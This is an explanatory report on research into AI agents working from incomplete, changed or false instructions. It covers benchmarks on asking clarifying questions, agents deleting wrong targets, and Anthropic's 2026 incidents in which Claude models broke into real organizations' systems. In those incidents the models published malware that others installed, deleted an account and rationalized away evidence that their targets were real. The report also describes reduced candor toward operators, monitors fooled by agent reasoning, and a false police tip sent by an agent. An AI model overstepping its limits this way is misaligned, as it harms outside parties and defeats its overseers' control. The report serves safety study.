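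Agents asked about fewer of the gaps in software tasks than in database tasks, except for the two GPT models, whose recall was low in both. The researchers think this is because models know so much about common programming practice that they always have a plausible default. A term used only in one company's database is easier to recognize as unknown.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

The researchers used an AI model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the model families failed differently. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind, without saying so. In another, the agent wrote a query that used a column on economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the live database. Gemini asked more questions on database tasks, 6.6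 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer.

Claude more often noticed that something was wrong and then handed in its work anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that it recognized it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", the cases where an agent pursued the wrong goal or made up information. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only nine of 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where the agent had no question tool. With the tool, the same kind of failure made up 8 of 20 cases for Claude and 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a very small difference. However, Claude was the only model that said outright that a task could not be done.

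A person or monitor checking the work can find a remark in the agent's log that the task is impossible, but the log will contain no sign of the problem if the agent never noticed that the instructions left something out.

### Training agents to ask

To test whether models could learn to ask better questions, the researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a reward makes successful behavior more likely. Each question that found a gap in the instructions earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the agent received up to one more point, depending on the share of the gaps it had found. Apart from this final bonus, a question raises the reward on average when it has more than a one in four chance of finding a gap, so the penalty for interrupting somebody unnecessarily is small.

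Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks improved its questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved its questions about databases, though these gains were smaller. The model had therefore learned something more general than what to ask about databases. The evidence is modest, because the test covered only 30 unseen tasks of each type, with the same simulated person answering.

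Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder was first in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a ranking that Scale Labs keeps up to date, with 79.67%, which would be 239 of the 300 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 77.33% and Grok 4.7 with 76.00%, both within the margin of error of first place. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 65.32%. Opus 4.6 scores 38.33% in this ranking but had a combined score of 24% in the original results, so comparisons within the ranking are safer than comparisons between the two sources.

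On that basis the best score has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6, but progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33%, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 39.67%. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and some developers may have trained their models on similar ones. That would raise their scores on this benchmark more than it would improve their behavior elsewhere.

AI agents still do much worse when they need to ask for missing information than when they have full instructions. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, an overview from October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.40% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software work with full instructions, but scored 57.00% on HiL-Bench. The two tests also differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so the 42-point gap is only a rough measure of how much missing information lowers performance.

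### Acting on the wrong target

A wrong guess in HiL-Bench produces a wrong answer, but in operations work, where agents deploy and maintain running systems, it can lead an agent to delete data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the agent to stay within the test environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced this.

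The researchers built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release, and wrote each in 32 ways, making 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do. Everything else stayed the same, including the correct action. Five combinations of model and agent software then worked through them without permission prompts, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run.

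Vague descriptions of the target caused the most harm. When the prompt named the exact target, agents did what the task required and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1% of these runs. Depending on the combination, agents touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

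Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). They did ask more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent facing four old branches has an obvious question to ask, which is which one the user means, whereas danger alone does not indicate that a fact is missing. An agent that asks only when it lacks a fact will go ahead with a dangerous action whenever it thinks it knows what the user wants.

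How often agents asked depended on both the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in one program and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this. The study's rates don't predict how often such accidents happen in practice, because it used small or older models and a person approving each action would have stopped some of the mistakes.

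### Unstated limits

Some gaps concern what the agent must not do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table compares the complete version with the three in which something was missing.

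| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents failed to finish when the instructions left out the goal, so the user could at least tell that something was wrong. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule, and a user who looked only at the result would see a completed task.

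The zero shows how completely the agents' good behavior depended on somebody stating the rules, since they followed them 98.7% of the time when given full instructions. It does not show disobedience, because the researchers judged the agents by rules the agents had never seen, in an environment deliberately built with tools for breaking them.

Answering the agents' questions would have helped little when the instructions left out constraints. Nobody answered questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. The share of runs that succeeded rose by an estimated 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. Even these estimates are generous,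 because they assume that asking a question recovers everything the instructions lacked. Permanent rules are safer in the standing instructions that some developers keep for their agents, because the agents then don't have to ask about them.

### Well-sourced answers to a different question

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what these agents do with vague questions. The team first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded questions after a disappointing answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information missing from the first, most often the scope, such as a time period or a group of people. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the agents' answers against the original, complete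 questions.

Scores on the vaguest versions were between 26% and 65% lower, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but in the two agents where the team could check this, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the sources would have found nothing wrong. The agent gave a broad answer to a broad question, so it is debatable whether this counts as an error, but the answer would not have helped the person who asked.

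In 48% to 93% of runs on the vaguest questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Two agents built for research asked the user for clarification in at most 2% of runs, while GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18%. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and carried on.

Stating an assumption did not improve the answers. In three of four comparisons, runs where the agent stated one lost more quality than runs where it noticed no gap, possibly because agents notice gaps mainly when the question is very unclear. But the scores cover only the first answer. A reader who sees the assumption at the top of a report can correct it at once, which would shorten the detection delay even if the report is no better.

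### What questions cost the user

People delegate work so that they can do something else. If the agent stops to ask a question, the job may stall until the user comes back, and an agent that checks every detail hands much of the work back to the user. Ask-F1 accounts for only part of this. It penalizes irrelevant questions, but it treats a relevant one the same whether the user can answer it in five seconds or has to spend an hour looking something up. It also gives a question about the color of a button as much weight as one about which database to delete, although whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do.

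Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task in HiL-Bench, which is not excessive for tasks it could hardly have solved otherwise. Answering them would be more annoying than answering the same number at once, because gaps turn up at different times. Everyday tasks should need fewer questions, since an agent can fill many ordinary gaps correctly. Agents are also a long way from asking too much at present, given how rarely Claude Code asked for clarification in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. Although the objection is a good reason to avoid indiscriminate questions, it is a poor reason for agents to keep asking as rarely as they do now.

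Training can also teach agents to ask fewer, more useful questions. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but not help the agent choose, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could settle the choice. HiL-Bench rewards any question that matches a listed gap. CLEAT instead runs the task from the same point with and without a given question, and uses the difference in results as the value of asking. This value can be zero or negative, because the agent may do well without the question or fail to use the answer. A small model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings, leading the next best method by up to 13.2 points.

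All this assumes that users answer well. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, where a person knew facts missing from the request and the records. The agents' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Zhou also recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. After an incorrect plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The simulated person in HiL-Bench gives the exact answer to every question it recognizes as relevant, so agents may gain less from asking real people. However, a real colleague might give a useful answer to a vague question that HiL-Bench would reject.

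The agents were also poor at choosing what to ask about. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. An agent that asked more questions without choosing them better would waste much of the user's time on irrelevant details.

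## When the user changes the request partway: the IntentFlux experiments

An agent that starts with complete instructions can still end up following the wrong ones, because users change their minds partway through. The agent rereads the conversation before each step, and canceled instructions stay in it, so the agent has to work out which later messages overrule which earlier ones. When it gets this wrong, the result can look sensible because it fulfills a request the user made earlier.

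*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntentFlux, a benchmark that measures the damage done when a user changes a request partway. It treats a request as a set of goals, and each change of mind as an edit that adds, deletes or replaces a goal. The agent should satisfy only the goals that remain at the end.

### How a canceled instruction survives

Suppose three customers of the imaginary invoice firm are late with their payments. Adler owes $300 and is 45 days late, Brook owes $200 and is 75 days late, and Cole owes $500 and is 90 days late. The owner asks an agent for a total, then changes the request three times.

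| What the owner does | Edit | Invoices that count now | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the total of invoices more than 30 days late | None | Adler, Brook, Cole | $1,000 |
| Leaves out Cole because of a dispute | Add | Adler, Brook | $500 |
| Raises the cutoff to 60 days | Replace | Brook | $200 |
| Settles the dispute and puts Cole back | Delete | Brook, Cole | $700 |

An agent that still uses the 30-day cutoff will answer $1,000, one that still leaves out Cole will answer $200, and one that makes both mistakes will answer $500. Each answer was right at some point, so an owner who scrolled back to check might find a message that seems to support it.

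A canceled instruction can also keep affecting an agent's work through the conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose the agent narrowed its working list to Adler and Brook after the second message. When the owner puts Cole back, the agent may drop the instruction to leave Cole out but keep using the two-customer list. Applying the 60-day cutoff to that list gives $200. Someone who checked only the agent's current instructions would miss the error, because the instruction that caused it is no longer among them.

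IntentFlux plants both types of outdated information. The 30-day cutoff would be a "variant", a plausible value the user later replaces. The exclusion of Cole would be a "decoy", a constraint the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change whether the answer passed. If Cole had been only ten days late, the final total would be the same with or without the exclusion, so a correct answer would not show that the agent had dropped the exclusion.

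### Results for eight models

The main test has 125 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming problems, school mathematics, database queries and document summaries. An AI model plays the user. In one version of each task, the user states the final request directly. In the others, the agent has to work out the same request from a longer conversation. These conversations contain up to one, three or five outdated values per goal, and up to the same number of withdrawn constraints. The user's last message asks for the answer without restating the current request.

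The table shows the share of tasks that earned full marks.

| Model | Stated directly | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
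| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Every model did worse at every level of change. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 tasks when the user stated the request directly and 23 in the hardest condition. The gap between those two conditions ranges from 34 to 45 percentage points across the models, with a margin of error of eight to ten points on each, so the table is weak evidence about which model handles changes best.

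The first column looks low for tasks this easy because Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on 42 of the 125 tasks in any condition. In those tasks, the agent writes a description or summary that is scored on a sliding scale. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 (95%) when it was given the request directly and 33 (40%) in the hardest condition.

These conversations are a stress test. In a larger set of 627 tasks built the same way, the hardest averaged 37 turns, which is long for a school mathematics problem. The simulated user followed the researchers' plan in 96 of the 100 messages they checked, but the plan had far more reversals than most people would make over a small task. The results show that models can lose track of a changing request, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

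### Changed requests, long conversations and scattered ones

Long conversations might be hard for models even if the user never changes the request. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with as many turns as the ones with changes, but in which the user stated the final request at the start and afterwards only confirmed that it still held. The model's mean score, counting partial credit, was 0.778 when the request came in a single message, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with changes. Length alone therefore accounts for only 0.044 of the 0.309 drop.

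Mathematics was an exception. The score on those 21 problems fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations, whether or not the user changed the request. The researchers put this down to the model committing to an answer too early.

The control also doesn't rule out another explanation. Its user gives the whole request in the first message, while the user in the changing conversations gives it in pieces, which can hurt performance even if the request never changes. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six types of task. When the models got the same fragments as one bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

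In one problem used by Laban and colleagues, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer before they have all the facts and then rely too heavily on those early answers. The models could still do the tasks. Their best runs were only 16% worse than when they got all the facts at once, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

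Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, separated the cost of scattering a request from the cost of changing it. They tested eight models on 414 tasks taken from the same collection:

| Version of the conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 91.73% |
| Request spread over several messages | 55.43% |
| Spread out, with clarifications that change nothing | 51.00% |
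| Spread out, with a change the user accepts | 49.88% |
| Spread out, with a change the user considers but rejects | 47.37% |

Scattering caused most of the loss. A single accepted change reduced performance barely more than the same amount of harmless discussion did, although a rejected one reduced it by nearly four points more. Scattering probably caused part of the loss in IntentFlux too, but its control cannot measure how much.

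Repeated changes are more harmful. In four of the models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.13 points. Four proposals that the user raised and then rejected lowered it by 20.77 points, even though the final task was the same as the original.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also reports that a few revisions do little harm. Revising two details lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 99% to 97%. Switching twice from one task to a related one lowered it to 87.5%, and a mixture of new details, revisions and switches lowered it to 80.5%.

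Models can learn to handle scattered requests better. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained small models to answer in a long conversation as they would if they had the whole request at once, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Agents that work on websites may also suffer less even without this training. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such agents, gave five recent models some of the requirements during the task instead of all at the start. Scores rose in 32% of cases, fell in 28% and stayed the same in the rest. That comparison covered only 30 tasks, and the later messages added requirements but never reversed any.

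### Whether the old instruction causes the error

Outdated instructions are a common source of error after a user changes a request, but many failures must have other causes. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models solved without a change but failed with one. After a rejected proposal, 59.63% of the wrong answers contained the rejected content, while 30.97% of those after an accepted change contained the requirement it had replaced.

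When Zhang and colleagues read failed IntentFlux conversations, they often found that the agent had correctly dropped a deleted goal but still got the task wrong. In tasks that involved calling software tools, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. The invoice agent would make this mistake if it treated the new cutoff of 60 as a dollar amount. A reviewer who only looks for traces of the old request would miss this mistake.

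### A smaller loss in live tool use

Most IntentFlux tasks end in a single answer. The researchers also ran Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services, where the agent had to act as the conversation went on. Its mean score fell from 0.697 with a direct request to 0.594 with a changing one, a much smaller drop than in the main test. It fully completed 19% of the tasks either way, so the changes affected only how much of the remaining tasks it got right.

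In another version, the user repeated the complete final request near the end of the conversation. The score was then 0.720, and the loss disappeared. The researchers warn benchmark builders about this, because a simulated user who sums up at the end gives the agent the answer it is being tested on. The result also suggests that repeating the full request near the end is an easy precaution for people working with an agent, although the evidence comes from one model.

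### Summaries and lists of current requirements

Users seldom repeat everything, so software might do it for them. Many agent programs already shorten long conversations automatically, mainly to save space. Zhang and colleagues tried two of them with Qwen3.5-122B. Deep Agents, which keeps a rolling summary, scored 0.354, and OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases, scored 0.392. Without either, the model scored 0.367. (This is lower than the 0.469 in the length experiment because the two experiments used different runs, so scores are comparable only within each one.)

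A summary can keep information that seems useful but is no longer true. It may record that the owner wanted invoices over 30 days late and later mentioned 60 days, so the agent has to work out which applies. It may also keep the list of two customers, because the list looks like useful progress and nothing around it in the summary contradicts it.

The researchers' own system, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements. A model called the tracker updates the list after each message from the user. The list separates what the user said from the conclusions that follow from it. When a requirement is dropped, StateForge also removes the conclusions that depend on it. Putting Cole back, for example, would remove both the exclusion and the two-customer list. StateForge then places the updated list just before the user's latest message and checks that the agent's final answer has the right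 format.

This raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfect list supplied by the researchers, the mean rose to 0.549, so the tracker's mistakes had lowered the score. Even with the perfect list, the model scored far below the 0.778 it reached with a direct request. The agent could still see the whole conversation, including everything the user had withdrawn.

It is less clear that the list itself produced the improvement. In a new run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two plainer recaps of the conversation that used the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Any careful restatement of what the user currently wants might work about as well.

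A poor list may be worse than none. In the same run, a tracker with 2 billion parameters lowered the score to 0.156, well below the model's score without help in the earlier comparison. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, so the tracker doesn't need to be as large as the agent. A later section covers separate monitors that do a similar task.

### Starting again or carrying on

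Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. This makes sense for a chatbot, where starting over loses little. An agent halfway through a job has also opened pages, filled in forms and ruled out options, and much of that work may still be useful.

The *DynaRev* experiments used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to compare several ways of handling a changed request during web tasks. When the agent carried on as before, it met an average of 64.7% of the requirements. Combining all the instructions so far into one updated request, while keeping the browser state and conversation history, raised this to 71.8% and took fewer steps. Rewriting the request and also resetting the browser lowered it to 52.5%, partly because the agent ran out of steps while repeating earlier work. Clearing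 the conversation history without rewriting the request made almost no difference, which suggests that old messages were not the main obstacle in these tasks.

The same benchmark gives users a reason to keep checking after a correction. An AI judge rated how agents responded in the steps right after a change, and it found the response suitable about two thirds of the time for all five models. But a suitable response was a weak predictor of the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 met 67.7% of the changed requirements when it had responded suitably and 62.8% when it had not. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a new condition made a cheaper option acceptable, but then chose the more expensive one. A user who checked only the agent's initial response would have thought the correction had worked.

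### Changes the user never announces

The simulated users in IntentFlux say when they change their minds, but real users may not, and they may also have explained their request badly to begin with. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) combined the two problems in tests of online shopping and of customer service for a shop and an airline. The user's opening request is faulty in some way, the user's goal can change without notice, and the agent has to ask questions to find out what the user wants.

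One simulated shopper wants black jeans in a particular size for under $20. If the agent asks about color, the question itself can prompt the shopper to switch to gray without fully saying so. Questions also use up the shopper's limited patience, and proposing the wrong product uses up more. Once too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

Asking the user questions helped, but by very different amounts across the three tests. In online shopping, agents that never asked succeeded in 52.54% of tasks, and the best agent that asked succeeded in 57.98%. The figures were 49.85% and 71.59% for the shop's customer service, and 46.64% and 59.49% for the airline. In the shopping test, agents that asked also had fewer failures in which the result matched a version of the request that the user had abandoned. Questions are therefore useful throughout a task,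 not only for filling gaps in the original request, but even the best agents failed more than a quarter of the time.

The researchers, most of whom work at ByteDance, also examined 16,596 conversations from an agent product already in use. Among those on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. The mismatched conversations took more tool calls and received lower ratings. The company has not released the data, and the 23.7% includes badly worded requests as well as changed ones, so it does not measure how often users change their minds.

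## When the agent is told something false at the start: Anthropic's 2026 test incidents

A user who leaves something out of a request, or changes it halfway, still knows what they want and can object when the result is wrong. People supervising an agent can't object in this way if they have the same wrong information as the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and its staff believed this too, but a configuration error had given the models access.

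Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data, the flag. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well the model can attack computer systems, so it ran them without its usual safeguards against hacking. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The four incidents took place over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no messages from a person during the run.

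The starting context contained a false statement about the internet, and the prompts never listed which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic had asked for attacks on computers, so whether an attack was harmless practice or a real break-in depended on whose computer it was.

### What the agents made of the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run and set out to publish a malicious package in a public software repository. When it encountered the repository's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote in its reasoning that this looked like the real internet, where publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of staging even though the date was correct. Fifteen outside systems later installed the package, and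 the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It believed the systems that installed the package were scripted actors in the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account. The agent had worked out that the internet was real, so its mistake was about what it had permission to do.

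An internal research model was making ordinary progress until its target machine reached the end of its 24-hour running time and the test environment shut it down. The agent searched for the machine and reached the internet. It spent a long time checking whether the systems it found were real. Their security certificates were genuine, but some replies came implausibly fast, which suggested a simulation. The agent wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighboring systems were targets for other contestants. After breaking into one of them, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped.

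An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outside organization's machine, which it took for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. It considered the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the test in only 1% of its reasoning passages. The run ended when the agent used up its text allowance.

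### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), placed less blame on the models. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. The agents had said they were in a simulation, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real.

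By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they said. It now faulted the models for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the agent had said so in only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, and an agent that trusts its instructions should partly discount contrary evidence.

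Another experiment is harder to explain by the agent's trust in its prompt. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment just as often, in about 45% of replays. If the false statement alone had caused its behavior, the agent should have become more cautious as its stated view changed. Only an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet made it abandon its route every time, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

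Evidence that access was forbidden changed Opus 4.7's behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the model still acted in 23% of replays, but in nearly all of those it only read information and changed nothing. It did not act in any replay where a message from the operator forbade access.

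The internal research model stopped without prompting, which makes it look like the most successful of the four. But when the researchers replayed the moment when it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A supervisor who had read only the original log would have thought this agent much safer than it was.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The evidence about the agents' candor is less clear. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic is also judging its own product, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

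### The prompt, the agents and the supervisors

The people running the tests were responsible for the conditions that made the incidents possible. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic acknowledges they could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live and reviewed them more thoroughly afterwards. It also thinks the agents would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits.

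A sentence in the prompt might not have been enough, though. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 mid-run to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. These replays began when the agent was already misbehaving, so a rule at the start might work better by preventing the misbehavior. Still, an instruction that weakens within three turns is poor protection in a run with almost 1,900 actions.

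The supervisors had also left the agents without a good way to stop. When the researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task and promised it would not lose points, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and nobody responded. That model bears the least blame of the four, and Anthropic is also less concerned about it than about the others.

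Mythos 5 bears the most responsibility because it kept acting after the evidence changed, and because it has behaved similarly when internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had enabled that access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations.

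Anthropic shares some of that blame. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It trained another without those tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that likely contributed to the model's behavior, though it does not single out the penalty on questions as a cause.

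### Who noticed, and when

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three of the four incidents. The earliest of the three dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months before anyone looked. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

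The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch of records that included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of roughly 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

The fastest check came from the software repository's automatic security system, an outside system that removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. It had no information about an exercise, so it treated the package as ordinary malicious software. But fifteen systems had already installed the package, so the removal could only limit the damage, and it did not lead Anthropic to the fault in its test.

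### Why a supervisor with the same belief misses the error

Suppose a supervisor is 99.9% sure that a test environment has no internet connection, then sees a log entry that is 20 times more likely if there is a connection than if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the supervisor should now put the chance of a connection at about 2%. A supervisor who initially put that chance at 10% should raise it to about 69%. These figures are invented, but they show that a confident supervisor can read the log carefully, reason correctly and still let the run continue.

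More evidence should eventually correct the mistake. Three independent lines of the same strength would bring the confident supervisor's estimate to 89%. But this works only if the supervisor treats each line as evidence. A reader who takes every realistic detail as proof of an elaborate simulation learns nothing from the next one, and that explanation appears repeatedly in Mythos 5's log.

The agent's false belief can mislead automated monitors in the same way. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor that reviews logs after the fact, and it flagged about 1% of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Monitors that act during a run also need some source of information besides the agent's own account.

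An independent check would have had to test the environment itself, not compare the agent's behavior with the prompt's description. The simplest test is to try to contact an outside server that the testers own. If the server registers a connection, the testers know the environment is open, because a simulation could not have reached the real server. An agent inside the environment cannot tell as easily, because a good enough replica could imitate any reply the agent receives.

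The check would have had to cover every machine the agent could reach, not just its own. In the Opus 4.7 incident the agent's own machine had direct internet access, but the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. The check also needed to establish whether any invented company shared its name with a real one, and whether the command for quitting worked. Because two of the agents lost their targets partway through, somebody also needed to confirm during the run that the task was still possible.

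### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers smaller errors in a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

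The best-known case occurred on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the agent filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Filling in a form is a reasonable sample task on most websites. Like the AM-BENCH instructions that left out the constraints, this instruction allowed an agent to complete the task as worded and still do something nobody would have allowed.

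*Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip about two months later. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent the tip. Officers, who had not known about it until then, found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. As with the software repository, a filter unrelated to the test had contained the error, but nobody was alerted to its cause.

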